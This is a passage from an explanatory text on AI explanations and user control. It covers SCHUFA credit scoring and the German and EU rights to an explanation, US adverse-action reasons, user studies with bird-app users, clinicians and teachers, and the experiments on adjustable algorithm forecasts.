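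### What counts as an explanation in Germany

Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) applied the judgment to the credit bureau SCHUFA on 21 October 2026. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case of a man who asked SCHUFA in 2023 for the data it held on him. He received a table of every score the bureau had sent to its customers in the previous year, with ratings from "++" to "--" for categories such as past payment problems and length of credit history. The estimates of the probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% in enquiries from the same bank, and SCHUFA didn't explain why they differed.

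The BGH held that such a table is not enough if the score led to an automated decision. In that case, SCHUFA would have to explain the criteria behind each rating, how it weights the categories, and anything obviously puzzling, such as widely differing scores. It would not have to disclose a complex formula or every step of the calculation.

The man has not won yet, because the BGH overturned the lower court's order and sent the case back. He has a right to an explanation only if a company relied heavily on the score when it made a decision about him, and the lower court had not established this. But the BGH made such reliance easier to prove. An applicant only needs to show that SCHUFA sent a company a score and that the company decided against him at around the same time. SCHUFA then has to rebut the presumption that the score was decisive. This is sensible, since an applicant can't see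 how the company reached its decision.

The BGH also found that the GDPR gives no right to information about how scientifically sound a scoring model is. An applicant may therefore learn why she got a low score without learning how often such scores are wrong.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides another right to an explanation. It covers decisions that have significant effects and that a company bases on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The person affected can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it would matter most when an employee makes the final decision and the GDPR right may not apply. It was originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk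 systems. An applicant should check the version of the Act in force before relying on this right.

### Principal reasons in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal anti-discrimination law, requires American lenders to give applicants the specific principal reasons for a refusal. In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2022) confirmed that this duty also applies to lenders who use complex algorithms. An American applicant doesn't have to show that a machine made the decision, as a European relying on the GDPR right usually does, but she is entitled only to the reasons. The European can ask how the company used her data to reach the result.

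On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew its 2022 guidance on complex models (*Withdrawn Guidance*). Lenders still owe applicants specific reasons, because the guidance only restated existing law. But applicants can no longer cite that guidance when a lender blames the complexity of its model.

A lender can also give a specific reason that is wrong. The CFPB (2023) said lenders may not pick a reason from the bureau's sample form if it doesn't accurately describe why the model refused the applicant. If a lender ticks "insufficient income" when the model's output depended on something else, the applicant may spend a year earning more and be refused again. An honest lender can make the same mistake, because the reasons given for a complex model's output often come from a second program that only approximates the model.

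### One refusal explained three ways

Suppose Lena applies for a loan from a lender that requires 550 points, and she scores 480. The lender and its points are invented.

| Criterion | Lena's record | Her points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | One unpaid bill | 180 | 300 |
| Other loans | Two | 150 | 250 |
| Age of oldest credit account | 2 years | 60 | 200 |
| Credit enquiries in the past year | Five | 60 | 150 |
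| Time at current address | 4 months | 30 | 100 |
| **Total** | | **480** | **1,000** |

If the lender gives Lena this table along with the points for every possible answer, she can work out her options. If the unpaid bill belongs to the previous tenant of her flat, she only needs to have the error corrected, which would add 120 points and bring her to 600. If the bill is hers, she could repay her loans. The lender awards 200 points for one loan and 250 for none, so repaying one would leave her at 530 and repaying both would bring her to 580. She can also object to the criteria, for example by asking why moving house should make her a worse borrower.

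If the lender gives Lena two principal reasons, they will probably be the age of her oldest account (140 points below the maximum) and the unpaid bill (120 below), because she lost the most points on those. She then knows to check the bill, but not whether correcting it would be enough to get her approved. If the bill is hers, the reasons are much less useful. She can't make her account older, and although she could repay her other loans, the lender hasn't mentioned them because she lost only 100 points on them.

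A counterfactual explanation might be: "Without the unpaid bill, we would have approved the loan." If the bill is an error, this is the most convenient of the three explanations, because Lena learns in one sentence what to correct and that correcting it will be enough. If the bill is hers, "Without your two other loans, we would have approved this one" would be more useful to her. Both sentences are true, and the lender or its software chooses which one she sees. Neither would help her object to the points for her address, because she would not know that it counted.

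A true counterfactual can also be bad advice. Suppose one of Lena's loans is her oldest credit account, and the lender counts only open accounts when it measures credit history. Repaying both loans would add 100 points but might subtract 40 for a shorter history. Her score would then be 540, and the lender would refuse her again. The lender might also raise its threshold before she reapplies.

### How people explore a decision

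*Outcome-Explorer* (Hoque and Mueller, 2021) presents a tool that accounts for such side effects. It shows the inputs as a diagram, with arrows from each input to whatever it influences. When the user changes one input, the tool updates the others that depend on it, along with the outcome.

Before designing it, they interviewed ten people without expertise in algorithms who had used online services such as credit card approvals and insurance. Eight said they would keep changing the inputs to get a better decision and work out the rules from the results. Eight also said they had wondered why a friend received a different decision. Six had needed a human agent because the automated service didn't give them the specific rules. The interviews suggest that some people look for counterfactuals without being offered any, but a sample of ten people recruited through social media posts and mailing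 lists can't show how common this is.

Hoque and Mueller then tested Outcome-Explorer with 18 lay users and compared it with SHAP, a popular method that estimates how much each input contributed to an output. People using Outcome-Explorer made 47% fewer changes to inputs that had no effect on the outcome, and the changes they made to those inputs were 36% smaller. They had evidently learned which inputs mattered. The test measured how efficiently people explored a model, so it doesn't establish that refused applicants would make better financial decisions.

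A real applicant can't experiment so freely either. Each new application Lena makes might add a credit enquiry to her record and lower her score. A lender could avoid this by offering a simulator that doesn't affect her record.

People may also find counterfactuals harder to understand than principal reasons, which resemble the feature importance that Xuan and colleagues tested. But principal reasons are probably easier to read too much into. Lena, for example, might assume that fixing the top one is enough to get the loan.

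### A credit score with twelve criteria

SCHUFA introduced a new score on 17 March 2026 (BBVA, *The new SCHUFA score*). It is the sum of points for twelve criteria, while the old system used about 100 criteria. According to Fiedler's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (2026), consumers can see the criteria and calculate the score themselves. The consumer finance site Biallo (2026) reports that, according to SCHUFA, age, origin, sex and name do not count.

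Ordinary people have a reason to read this parameter-level detail, because SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, and a phone contract or a current account can depend on its scores. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a review by Germany's federation of consumer organisations (vzbv), is the best evidence so far on how people have used the new score. It covers cases that advice centres recorded between March and May 2026. Advisers select particularly striking cases, so the review can show what kinds of problems occur but not how common they are.

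Some people tried to correct errors. Visible criteria had helped one man find a possible error in the recorded age of his address. When he asked SCHUFA to change it, the bureau requested a registration certificate that he would have had to pay for, and did not tell him where it had obtained the data. He still needed an affordable way to correct the record. Another person wrote in early April and had received no reply a month later.

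Others contested the result. A man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts objected to his score of 695. Another person asked for a review and was told only that the score was correct. A 22-year-old complained that the system treats the short credit and address histories of young people as risks. Another consumer asked what his flat had to do with his finances. The published list at least let people make fairly specific objections, even when SCHUFA didn't change the score. They could hardly have made them about a model with about 100 undisclosed criteria.

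People who wanted to improve their scores found many of the criteria hard to change. They couldn't quickly acquire a 15-year-old credit card, for example, or control how often companies made enquiries about them. Some said they had lost points for switching to a cheaper provider and now felt they had to plan such decisions around the score. This gives them some control, but it is rather perverse, because someone who stays with an expensive bank to protect her score has less money for her bills. If many people did this, the score might also become worse at predicting who pays.

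Some complainants still couldn't tell why their rating had fallen, even though anyone can add up the new score. One likely reason is that the points show how the new total was calculated, but people wanted to know why it was worse than their old rating, which came from another model. Others may not have seen the points. The day after the launch, *SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) reported a survey finding that most Germans had never looked up their score.

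A more serious limitation is that the lender may not use the score that the consumer can calculate. Around 25% of the companies that had bought SCHUFA's older industry scores use the new one, including only eight of its 100 largest score customers, according to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*. SCHUFA expected the share to reach about 50% by the end of 2026. Hesse (2026) reports in *Neuer Schufa-Score* that reporters from the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* also found other models alongside the new score, including one for mortgages. SCHUFA has rejected the criticism that it lacks transparency. But a mortgage applicant who improves her twelve-criteria score could be in much the same position as CK, who received a good score while the phone operator acted on a bad one.

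A new German law on credit scoring took effect on 20 November 2026. According to Schaaf's *Schufa* (2026), SCHUFA must now disclose what influences its score most. The law also bars scores from using certain data, including names, account movements and addresses (Mittelstand Cafe, *Kreditscoring ab 20. November 2026*, 2026). If the ban on address data also covers how long someone has lived at an address, people who lost points for moving house have a stronger objection than before.

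Germany's data protection authorities hold that the law applies directly only to automated decisions (Datenschutzkonferenz, *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten*, 2026). They add that companies should still consider its restrictions on data when they use scores in other ways. There may also be disputes over how many influences SCHUFA has to name. A month earlier, the BGH had found an order to disclose the criteria with the "strongest" influence too vague. A German applicant who learns only the strongest influences will be in roughly the same position as Lena, who knew from her principal reasons about the bill but not whether correcting it would get her the loan.

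## What users ask for: a bird app, a hospital and a school

Researchers have interviewed doctors, teachers, users of a bird identification app, and members of the public in Vancouver to find out what they need when they act on a model's output. The people interviewed mostly wanted help with their next step, such as taking a better photo or phoning a colleague. Few wanted the model's internal numbers.

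### Who the researchers interviewed

For *Help Me Help the AI* (2023), Kim, Watkins and colleagues interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a free phone app from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology. The user uploads a photo or sound recording, and the app lists the birds that match it best, with reference photos and sounds. The researchers advertised on Twitter and in online groups, including one for birders, then chose respondents to cover every combination of low, medium and high knowledge of birds and of AI. Five of the 20 used, studied or worked with AI in their daily lives, so they can't be counted as people without AI training. All 20 were active users, and 19 opened the app at least once a week. People who had tried it and given up might have asked for other things.

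For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers. Each doctor imagined being in charge of a patient whom other doctors also treat, at a large hospital where an AI system recommends drug doses. Each teacher imagined using an AI system to place students in computer science courses, with help from other school staff. The researchers showed each participant a realistic picture of the system's screen. The buttons did nothing, so participants described what they expected each one to do and how they would act on the result. Three of the teachers taught some AI in their classes and probably knew more about it than most teachers.

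*Invisible Users* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 32 adults in Vancouver with no technical knowledge of AI. *EUCA* (2021), a longer account of the same study, contains more of their comments. The participants imagined four tasks: pricing a house to sell, checking their own risk of diabetes, deciding whether to buy a self-driving car, and preparing for a biology exam with a bird recognition tool. For each task, the researchers named a goal, such as deciding whether to trust the tool, and asked what information the person would want. They then laid out cards, each showing one kind of explanation, and the person picked, ranked and combined the useful ones. This produced 248 sets of cards.

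These are small groups of volunteers, so they can show what kinds of things people ask for but are a poor guide to how many people would ask for each. The Vancouver interviews took place in 2019 and the Merlin interviews in the summer of 2022, before chatbots made AI familiar to most people, so some attitudes may have changed.

### Curiosity and effort

Kim and colleagues gave the Merlin users a list of possible questions about the app, from the size of its training data to why it had not named a different bird. For every question, most or all of the 20 users said they already had a good idea of the answer or were curious to know more. From this survey alone, a developer could conclude that users want to know everything about the app.

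When the researchers then asked how much effort people would make to find out, they found much less curiosity. Ten participants would not go far out of their way, though some of them would listen to a podcast or read a page of documentation if it was easy to find. One preferred to know nothing about how the app works, to avoid "ruin[ing] the mystique". Three of the five people with a strong AI background were much keener and talked about contacting the developers or experimenting with the data themselves. Three enthusiastic birders with a moderate knowledge of AI were also unusually curious, especially about hard cases such as mockingbirds, which imitate other species.

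This is a good reason to be wary of surveys that ask people whether they would like an explanation, because saying yes takes no effort. It also supports hiding technical detail until someone asks for it, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested for the apartment formula and several of the Vancouver participants proposed for the more complicated cards.

### Help with the next bird

When discussing their use of the app, all 20 participants, despite their different backgrounds, asked for practically useful information that would help them get better results. They did so before the researchers had shown them any explanations. However, each specific request came from only a minority of participants.

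Six people wanted to know what the app is good and bad at. Some had tried to find out by playing it other animals' sounds or their own bird impressions. Others shortened a recording or removed the location to see whether the answer changed.

Eight users wanted the app to show its level of confidence. A ninth would have accepted a written warning that the match might not be exact, or a less specific answer, such as "wren family".

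Four users of the bird app wanted more detailed answers that they could check. When several birds sing at once, it is hard to tell which sound the app has assigned to which species, so one person wanted it to mark the relevant seconds of the recording. The other three wanted to know what type of call the app had detected. Each species makes many sounds, so a user who doesn't know the type of call has to play one reference recording after another to find the match.

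Four people also wanted to learn how to give the app better photos or recordings. One had already learned by trial and error to photograph the bird from the side, in good light, with nothing in front of it, and to increase the contrast or brightness if necessary. The app could show every new user this advice in a sentence. Its developers could find out which photos work by testing the app on thousands of them, without looking inside the model.

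These requests fit the way people already treated the app's answers. *Humans, AI, and Context* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper on trust from the same interviews, found that most participants thought the app was right at least nine times out of ten but still checked individual answers. They were more suspicious when it named a bird rare in the area, or one of the small brown species that even experts confuse. They compared their photos with the reference photos, looked for birds the app had identified only by sound, or asked other birders. Four participants considered checking essential and would disregard an answer they could not confirm.

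Three beginners could do little of this. One said the app had been perfect as far as they could tell, but they didn't know enough to notice a mistake. Two of the three had a strong AI background, but this evidently didn't help them tell a sparrow from a warbler. A warning such as "people often confuse this species with two others" would probably help beginners most, because experienced birders already know when to be doubtful.

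The researchers also asked whether participants would recommend Merlin to a vet who needed to identify a sick bird's species to treat it. Some thought it was worth a try. Others pointed out that sick birds are often young and harder to identify, or that the app had probably been trained on few sick birds. A test on young or sick birds might have settled the matter for them, but Merlin's overall accuracy would not have.

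### Four explanations of the same bird

Near the end of each interview, Kim and colleagues showed participants three real answers from Merlin. One was correct, one was a mistake that an experienced birder might also make, and one was a mistake that no person would make. Each came with four explanations. The researchers had no access to Merlin's model, so they invented the explanations and told participants so.

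| Explanation | What people saw | How they reacted |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Red patches over the areas of the photo that mattered most | Mixed. Some could see how the app had gone wrong, but ten found it too coarse, because it mostly just highlighted the bird |
| Similar examples | Training photos that the model considers most like the user's | Easy to understand, but eight found them uninformative, and the app already shows reference photos |
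| Concepts | Features such as "long beak" and "white body", each with a number, and a total score | Mostly liked, but the features were too general and seven people wanted clearer numbers |
| Prototypes | Boxes around parts of the bird, each matched to a similar part in a training photo | The favourite of 14 people, with complaints about clutter and about uninteresting parts such as feet |

People liked the explanations based on concepts and prototypes because these describe a bird one body part at a time, as birders do when they reason and teach. People could also check each part of an explanation separately. If an explanation includes red feathers and the bird has none, the user has a reason to doubt the answer.

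Of the four explanations, only the concept explanation gave parameter-level detail, showing a coefficient next to each feature. One participant with a strong AI background asked, "Is 1.7 good?" Even someone with AI training can't tell whether 1.7 is a lot without knowing how large the other coefficients are or what total a different species would have scored. Four people, most of them with little knowledge of AI, found the explanation overwhelming or unattractive. Three liked the total score because they took it as a measure of the app's confidence, although a sum of coefficients is not a probability.

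Kim and colleagues would design an explanation for Merlin with boxes on the photo and a short description that appears when the user taps one. The coefficients would be optional. This would suit people's most common purpose, which was learning to identify birds themselves, but it would not meet some of their earlier requests. A box around a wing doesn't show that the app is unreliable on young birds, and at best it hints indirectly at how to take a better photo. One participant asked of the heatmaps and similar examples, "Does it make you take a different photo?"

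Nobody had to use these explanations to identify a bird, so the ranking shows only what people liked. In the experiment on the fat content of meals, most people preferred the explanation that left them worse at catching wrong advice, and research on skin lesions has found a similar mismatch between how much people liked explanations and how well they decided. Two of the Merlin users worried that a convincing explanation would make a beginner more likely to believe a wrong identification, and one added that the beginner would then learn the wrong bird.

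### From information to action

Mansi and colleagues recorded what doctors and teachers wanted to know and what they would do once they knew it. They sorted the information into twelve categories, which fall into four groups:

- **The model's output:** which of the patient's or student's data influenced it, and how different data would have changed it
- **The making of the model:** its technical specification, the developers' assumptions about how people would use it, and the sources of its data
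- **The setting:** outside references such as medical guidelines, the qualifications of the people involved, other users' experiences, and who else has a part in the decision
- **Responsibility:** how to get help or report an error, the consequences for the user, and the consequences for patients, students and families

Only the first five categories are about the model and how it was made. Participants mentioned outside references more often than any other category. Doctors expected to look up research and treatment guidelines from the same screen, and one teacher liked a chart that compared a student's skills with the state average. Participants also did not separate the model from the interface, and considered a "contact us" button as much a part of the AI system as the recommended dose.

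The researchers counted 60 different actions. Thirteen take place inside the system, such as correcting a patient's data or requesting support. Seventeen take place outside it, such as phoning a pharmacist or talking to a parent. The other 30 are changes in what a person believes, feels or intends, such as noticing a second treatment option or deciding that the advice fits the guidelines. One doctor said they would trust the model more if they had information about its inputs, but conceded that this was not "an active verb".

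Changes of belief came up 2,190 times in the interviews, compared with 200 actions inside the system and 270 outside it. The imbalance partly reflects the method, because participants were thinking aloud in front of a screen that didn't work and could do little else. The researchers also drew these 2,660 actions from 737 quotations, so each quotation produced between three and four on average. Still, it makes sense to include changes of belief. A doctor who reads an explanation and leaves the dose as it is has used the information, even though an observer would see no change.

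Some of the requests show how information leads to an action. If a doctor can see why a colleague rejected the drug the system recommends, the reason may reveal a problem the doctor would otherwise discover later, such as a side effect the patient has already had. The doctor can then choose another drug or contact the colleague. One participant would interpret a rejection by a pain specialist differently from one by a third-year resident, so the system would have to show who made the decision as well as why.

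Another doctor wanted to see the price of each drug next to the recommendation, to judge whether the patient could afford to keep taking it. Affordability may affect the patient's health as much as the dose does, since a drug the patient stops buying does no good. The hospital could add prices to the screen without changing or explaining the model.

A teacher wanted to know how quickly the system would act on a reported error. If an update took a semester, students could already be in the wrong course, and the teacher would lose faith in the system. A doctor said 20 minutes was an acceptable wait for a medical question. Someone who knows the waiting time can choose whether to rely on a correction or decide without the system.

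All these actions were hypothetical. A doctor who says in an interview that they would phone a pharmacist may not have time to do so on a busy ward, so the interviews don't establish how clinicians handle real treatment advice.

### What people do with an accuracy figure

A model's technical specification includes the name of its algorithm, a description of how it works, and performance figures such as accuracy. One teacher said that knowing the system was accurate would motivate them to use it. Another was unsure what accuracy meant or what value would be acceptable, but asked what happens to the other 5% if 95% of the results are right, and whether those people would know how to correct the mistake.

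If a school places 200 students with this system, about ten will end up in the wrong course, and the accuracy figure doesn't identify them. To help them, the teacher needs to know which kinds of student the system tends to misplace and how to change a placement. Mansi and colleagues found that the specification was most useful when people could connect it to an action, such as changing a placement. Otherwise they mainly used it to judge the model or adjust their expectations.

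Users acted even less on the developers' assumptions about how people would use the system. One doctor said a wrong assumption wouldn't matter if the system still gave the right answer, and one teacher did not care about the assumptions as long as the output was favourable.

Some people may want only an accuracy figure. One Vancouver participant said this would be enough for the diabetes tool, because they lacked the medical knowledge to judge its reasoning. This is sensible, because reasons a person can't check add little to a good test result, provided the test included people like them. Almost everyone in the study understood accuracy as the share of correct answers, but many struggled with the margin of error on a house price.

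### How the goal changes the request

Of the three studies, the Vancouver study best shows how the same person can want different information at different times. Someone deciding whether to trust the diabetes tool wants to know how accurate it is and which factors it uses. Some people would also check how many cases it was trained on, or whether a health authority had approved it. Someone from a group that medical research has neglected wants to know whether it works equally well for people like them.

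What people ask for changes again once they see a result. If it matches what they expected, they may not read an explanation. If it doesn't, most want to see the main factors, and some want to check the data they entered, in case the tool lacks something they know about themselves. One participant said that once they trusted the tool, they would care more about how to reduce a high risk than about the reasons for it. People who planned to discuss the result with their family or doctor often wanted a short report, though some would not have mentioned the AI.

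People wanted to know how the self-driving car performs in extreme situations, such as when a pedestrian or a dog runs into the road. Its average performance did not reassure them about such situations.

The card that listed the most important factors suited many of these goals. People included it in 143 of the 248 sets and, Jin and colleagues report, chose it more than half the time for eight of the eleven goals. But it can mislead someone who wants to improve their result. One participant saw that body weight ranked above exercise in the diabetes prediction and decided to change their diet instead of going to the gym every day. The ranking only shows how much the model relied on each factor. It doesn't show how much more exercise would lower the person's risk, and exercise can also reduce weight.

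The same participant made better use of a card that plotted predicted risk against exercise. They noticed that a small increase in exercise would make a large difference on the steep part of the curve and very little on the flat part. This is closer to what they needed to know, but like the price per bathroom, the curve describes a pattern in the data, not the effect of making a change.

People who wanted to improve a result looked for factors they could control and ignored the rest. One homeowner would have chosen only the counterfactual card, because no other card showed how to increase the price. Jin and colleagues add that knowing which factors are controllable gives people a sense of control, but that feeling is worth having only if changing those factors improves the result.

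People also found uses for information that its designers may not have intended. The house-price tool gave a range of $638,000 to $662,000, and one person would have asked for the higher price to earn more or the lower one to sell quickly. This is a reasonable selling plan, but the range shows only how uncertain the estimate is, and not how long the house would take to sell at either price.

The researchers supplied the goals and made up the contents of the cards, so people might not pursue all these goals without prompting. Comparing the goals is still informative, because the same participants saw the same cards for each goal and made different choices.

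### Which requests need the model's numbers

The table lists the main requests from the three studies. None of the researchers sorted the requests by whether they require parameter-level detail, so the last column is an inference.

| Information wanted | Who wanted it | What they could do with it | Do they need to see parameter-level detail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the app is unreliable | Merlin users | Check the answer elsewhere | No, test results for different kinds of bird |
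| How to take a better photo | Merlin users | Retake it | No, tests on good and bad photos |
| Which part of a recording contains which bird | Merlin users | Replay it and compare | No, a time next to each name |
| How likely the answer is to be right | Merlin users | Decide whether to check it | No, one calibrated figure |
| Why a colleague rejected the advice | Doctors | Choose another drug or call the colleague | No, a record of past decisions |
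| How soon a correction takes effect | Teachers | Wait for it or decide without the system | No, a stated waiting time |
| Whether the tool works for people like me | Vancouver participants | Discount the result if it doesn't | No, test results for each group |
| What I can change to improve my result | Vancouver participants | Change a habit or renovate a house | No, but they need evidence about causes |
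| Which factors mattered most | Vancouver participants | Compare them with their own judgement | Usually not, because a ranking is enough |
| How the system weights its factors | Some doctors and teachers | Judge the model or ask for a change to it | Yes |

Software may need the model's internal numbers to produce some of this information, such as the ranking of factors, but the person doesn't need to see those numbers. Some Merlin users with a strong AI background did ask for more numbers than the mock-ups contained, and some of the doctors and teachers wanted to change how the model worked.

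The kind of model probably matters too. SCHUFA's published criteria gave consumers something to check and dispute, but a Merlin user can't read the app's weights or change the bird being identified. People might ask for a formula more often if it were short enough to use and they had a good reason to use it.

People can also ask for information they would have trouble using. Eight of the Merlin users wanted a confidence figure, but some Vancouver participants could not make sense of one until the researchers explained it. Others found a high figure so persuasive that they might abandon their own judgement. One said that if the tool's estimate of a house price differed from theirs and had a very high confidence figure, they would want to know why their own estimate was wrong.

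## Adjusting or refusing the advice: intensive care and test-score forecasts

The doctors Mansi and colleagues interviewed had a non-working screen in front of them, so they could only describe what they would do with a recommended dose. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues gave 24 intensive-care clinicians advice from a working model and recorded how they used it. The clinicians could follow, refuse or change the advice, and half of them tended to accept some parts of a recommendation and reject others.

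### Advice on treating sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection causes inflammation and damages organs. Doctors commonly treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Guidelines leave room for judgement about how much of each a patient needs and when, so experienced doctors often disagree.

The model was a rebuilt version of the AI Clinician, a well-known research system. It sorts patients into 750 groups by vital signs, laboratory results and similar data, then uses the records of 18,143 patients to estimate which of 25 treatments would lead to the fewest deaths in each group. Each treatment combines one of five levels of fluids with one of five levels of vasopressor, and the model makes a new recommendation every four hours. Nobody can measure its accuracy directly from old records, because those records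 don't show what would have happened to a patient under a different treatment.

Each clinician treated four patients from real hospital records while thinking aloud. The patients came in random order, but the displays always came in this order:

- no AI advice
- a recommendation in words
- the recommendation with a chart of the five measurements that did most to place the patient in her group
- the recommendation with a chart of five possible treatments, ranked by the model's score and coloured by how often clinicians had chosen each one for similar patients

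The clinicians then decided whether to raise, lower or maintain the fluids and the vasopressor. The researchers had deliberately picked moments when the model's advice differed from what clinicians had most often done, so this was a hard test of whether people would follow it.

### Better ratings, much the same decisions

On a seven-point scale, clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful with the chart of measurements than without it, and 1.08 points better for their confidence. But their confidence ratings for each treatment decision did not differ reliably between displays. They found cases about a point harder with the chart of alternative treatments than with no AI. Because the order of the displays was fixed, some of these differences may reflect growing familiarity with the system.

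The explanations made no visible difference to how often clinicians agreed with the model. Clinicians chose its treatment about 42% of the time whichever version of the advice they saw, and 33% of the time when they saw no advice. Each display had only 24 decisions, so the gap between seeing advice and seeing none is ten decisions against eight, which could easily be chance.

The advice may still have influenced the clinicians. Their decisions matched the treatment that most of the senior doctors favoured 63% of the time without the advice and 50% of the time with it. This comparison is slightly biased against the advice, because the researchers inferred the senior doctors' preference from decisions made without AI. Of the 36 decisions made with the advice that differed from the senior doctors' choice, only six matched the model's recommendation completely.

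The chart of measurements also had a limitation that the ratings did not reveal. It showed why the model had placed the patient in a group, but not why the model recommended a certain treatment for that group. One clinician wondered why a low blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory value related to kidney function, would be a reason to start fluids rather than vasopressors. The chart didn't show this, and the clinician went against the advice.

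### Accepting part of a recommendation

Sivaraman and colleagues sorted the clinicians by what they said while deciding. Seven never let the advice affect a decision. Three either followed it completely or decided alone, and mostly followed it when they were unsure. Two accepted at least part of it every time. The other twelve "negotiated", meaning they might accept one part of a recommendation and reject, change or postpone another. These twelve still ignored the advice in half their decisions, but they found it more useful than the other clinicians did (4.6 against 2.8 on the seven-point scale). Seniority did not seem to explain the differences. Both clinicians who always accepted something were attending physicians, the most senior group.

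A recommendation to start fluids at one rate and a vasopressor at another contains several decisions, and a clinician needs different information for each.

Clinicians wanted to compare the likely results of treatments before choosing one, and several liked the chart of alternatives for this reason. One had planned to restart vasopressors but switched to fluids after seeing how few clinicians would have restarted them. Others distrusted the part of the chart that showed how common each treatment was, because a common treatment isn't necessarily a good one.

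Clinicians often rejected advice because of the dose. The model's dose levels came from dividing past doses into equally common ranges, and its fluid doses were far lower than clinicians were used to ordering. One clinician compared 75 ml over four hours to "sprinkling water on her". A clinician who sees such a figure may dismiss the whole recommendation, even if the patient needs fluids. The researchers suggest recommending only the general treatment unless the exact dose is known to affect survival. However, one clinician was glad to let the model choose the dose when it looked plausible, because that left one less decision to make.

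Timing caused a different problem. One clinician did not object to a vasopressor but would have started with fluids and added the vasopressor within a couple of hours if the patient did not respond. The model couldn't recommend this plan because it worked in four-hour steps. Sivaraman and colleagues propose that such a system compare starting both treatments together with starting one after the other.

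Eleven clinicians also wanted to examine the patient, for example by raising her legs to see whether she would respond to more fluid, or by using an ultrasound scanner. The model had no results from such examinations. A clinician who knows this can judge how much an examination should count against the model's advice. Knowing which result would have changed the recommendation would help even more.

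Finally, clinicians wanted evidence, such as a randomised trial, that using the model improves patients' outcomes. The on-screen explanations couldn't provide it.

This kind of information would let a clinician refuse one part of the advice without discarding the rest, but it is unclear whether patients would benefit. The model scored particular combinations of treatments, so a clinician who gives the recommended fluids but postpones the recommended vasopressor is following a plan that the model never scored. A trial that recorded only whether clinicians accepted or rejected the advice would also miss much of what they did.

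### Forecasts that people can change

Test scores are easier to study because every forecast has a right answer. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, used them to find out whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could alter its forecasts. The same researchers had earlier found that most people were willing to use a model until they saw it make mistakes. After that, they tended to prefer a person's forecasts, even if they had seen that the person was less accurate. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

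In the first experiment, 288 people forecast how 20 real high-school students had done on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. They gave each forecast as a percentile, which is roughly the percentage of other students that the student outscored. Participants learned that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They could earn up to $5 for accuracy. Before starting, most had to choose whether to use the model's forecasts or their own for all 20 students. The groups differed in what they could do to the model's forecasts if they chose them.

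The second experiment, with 816 people online, tested tighter limits.

| Changes allowed | Chose the model, first experiment | Chose the model, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Ten of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% | – |
| Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Every forecast, by up to 5 percentiles | – | 71% |
| Every forecast, by up to 2 percentiles | – | 68% |

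In both experiments, people who could adjust the model's forecasts made more accurate forecasts and earned more, mainly because more of them used the model, not because their changes improved it. On average, they also adjusted forecasts by less than they were allowed to. In the second experiment, people with a limit of 10 percentiles changed forecasts by an average of 5, and those with a limit of 2 changed them by 1.3.

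A third experiment, with 818 people, tested what happens after people have used a model and learned how large their errors were. Participants had to use one method for ten forecasts and could then choose a method for ten more. People who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts were more satisfied than people who hadn't, and they were about equally satisfied whether they could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles or by any amount. For the second ten forecasts, 30% of the people who had been able to make adjustments chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to use it unchanged. However, the people who had been forced to use the model had made no forecasts of their own, so they had no evidence of how badly they might do.

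In the second round, people who adjusted the model within the limit were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, and those who used it unchanged were off by 18.2, which is not a reliable difference. Those who adjusted it without a limit were off by 20.3, and those who relied on their own forecasts were off by 24.5. People chose these methods themselves, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But people were randomly offered limited or unlimited adjustment, and those offered limited adjustment did better.

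People also prefer adjustable forecasts when the forecasts come from another person. In a further experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some people a model's forecasts and others another person's. When people could change the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles, the share who chose to use them rose from 46% to 69% for the model's forecasts and from 21% to 41% for the other person's.

### Real and apparent control

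Control is real if using it can change the result enough to matter to the person, and only apparent if people feel they have a say but their choices make little or no difference.

Letting people adjust a model's forecast by at most 2 percentiles gives them little more than the appearance of control. Suppose the model puts a student at the 60th percentile and she is really at the 42nd, an error of about the usual size. A participant could lower the forecast only to the 58th percentile, which is still wrong by 16. The bonus fell in steps of 5 percentiles of error, so an adjustment this small would seldom have changed anyone's pay. The researchers told participants about the limit, so they were not deceived. Even so, allowing these small adjustments raised the share who chose the model from 47% to 68%.

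In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. Similarly, *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) cites research in which people became overconfident after receiving explanations that contained no useful information.

Greater acceptance helped the test-score forecasters because their model was better than they were. The same small freedom could do harm if the model were bad. Suppose people's own forecasts are off by 24.5 percentiles and the model's by 18.2, as in the third experiment. If the share of people using the model rises from 47% to 68%, the average error falls from about 21.5 to 20.2. Now suppose the model is off by 30 and its maker doesn't tell them. The same rise in use would raise the average error from about 27.1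 to 28.2. Dietvorst and colleagues did not test a model this bad, and people might notice its errors and abandon it. But a company can't tell from higher acceptance alone whether its customers are better off.

Adjustments can also make a good model's forecasts worse. Sele and Chugunova (2024) found in *Putting a Human in the Loop* that people were more willing to use automated decisions when they could adjust them, but that the decisions became less accurate.

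### Replications, and control over how a model works

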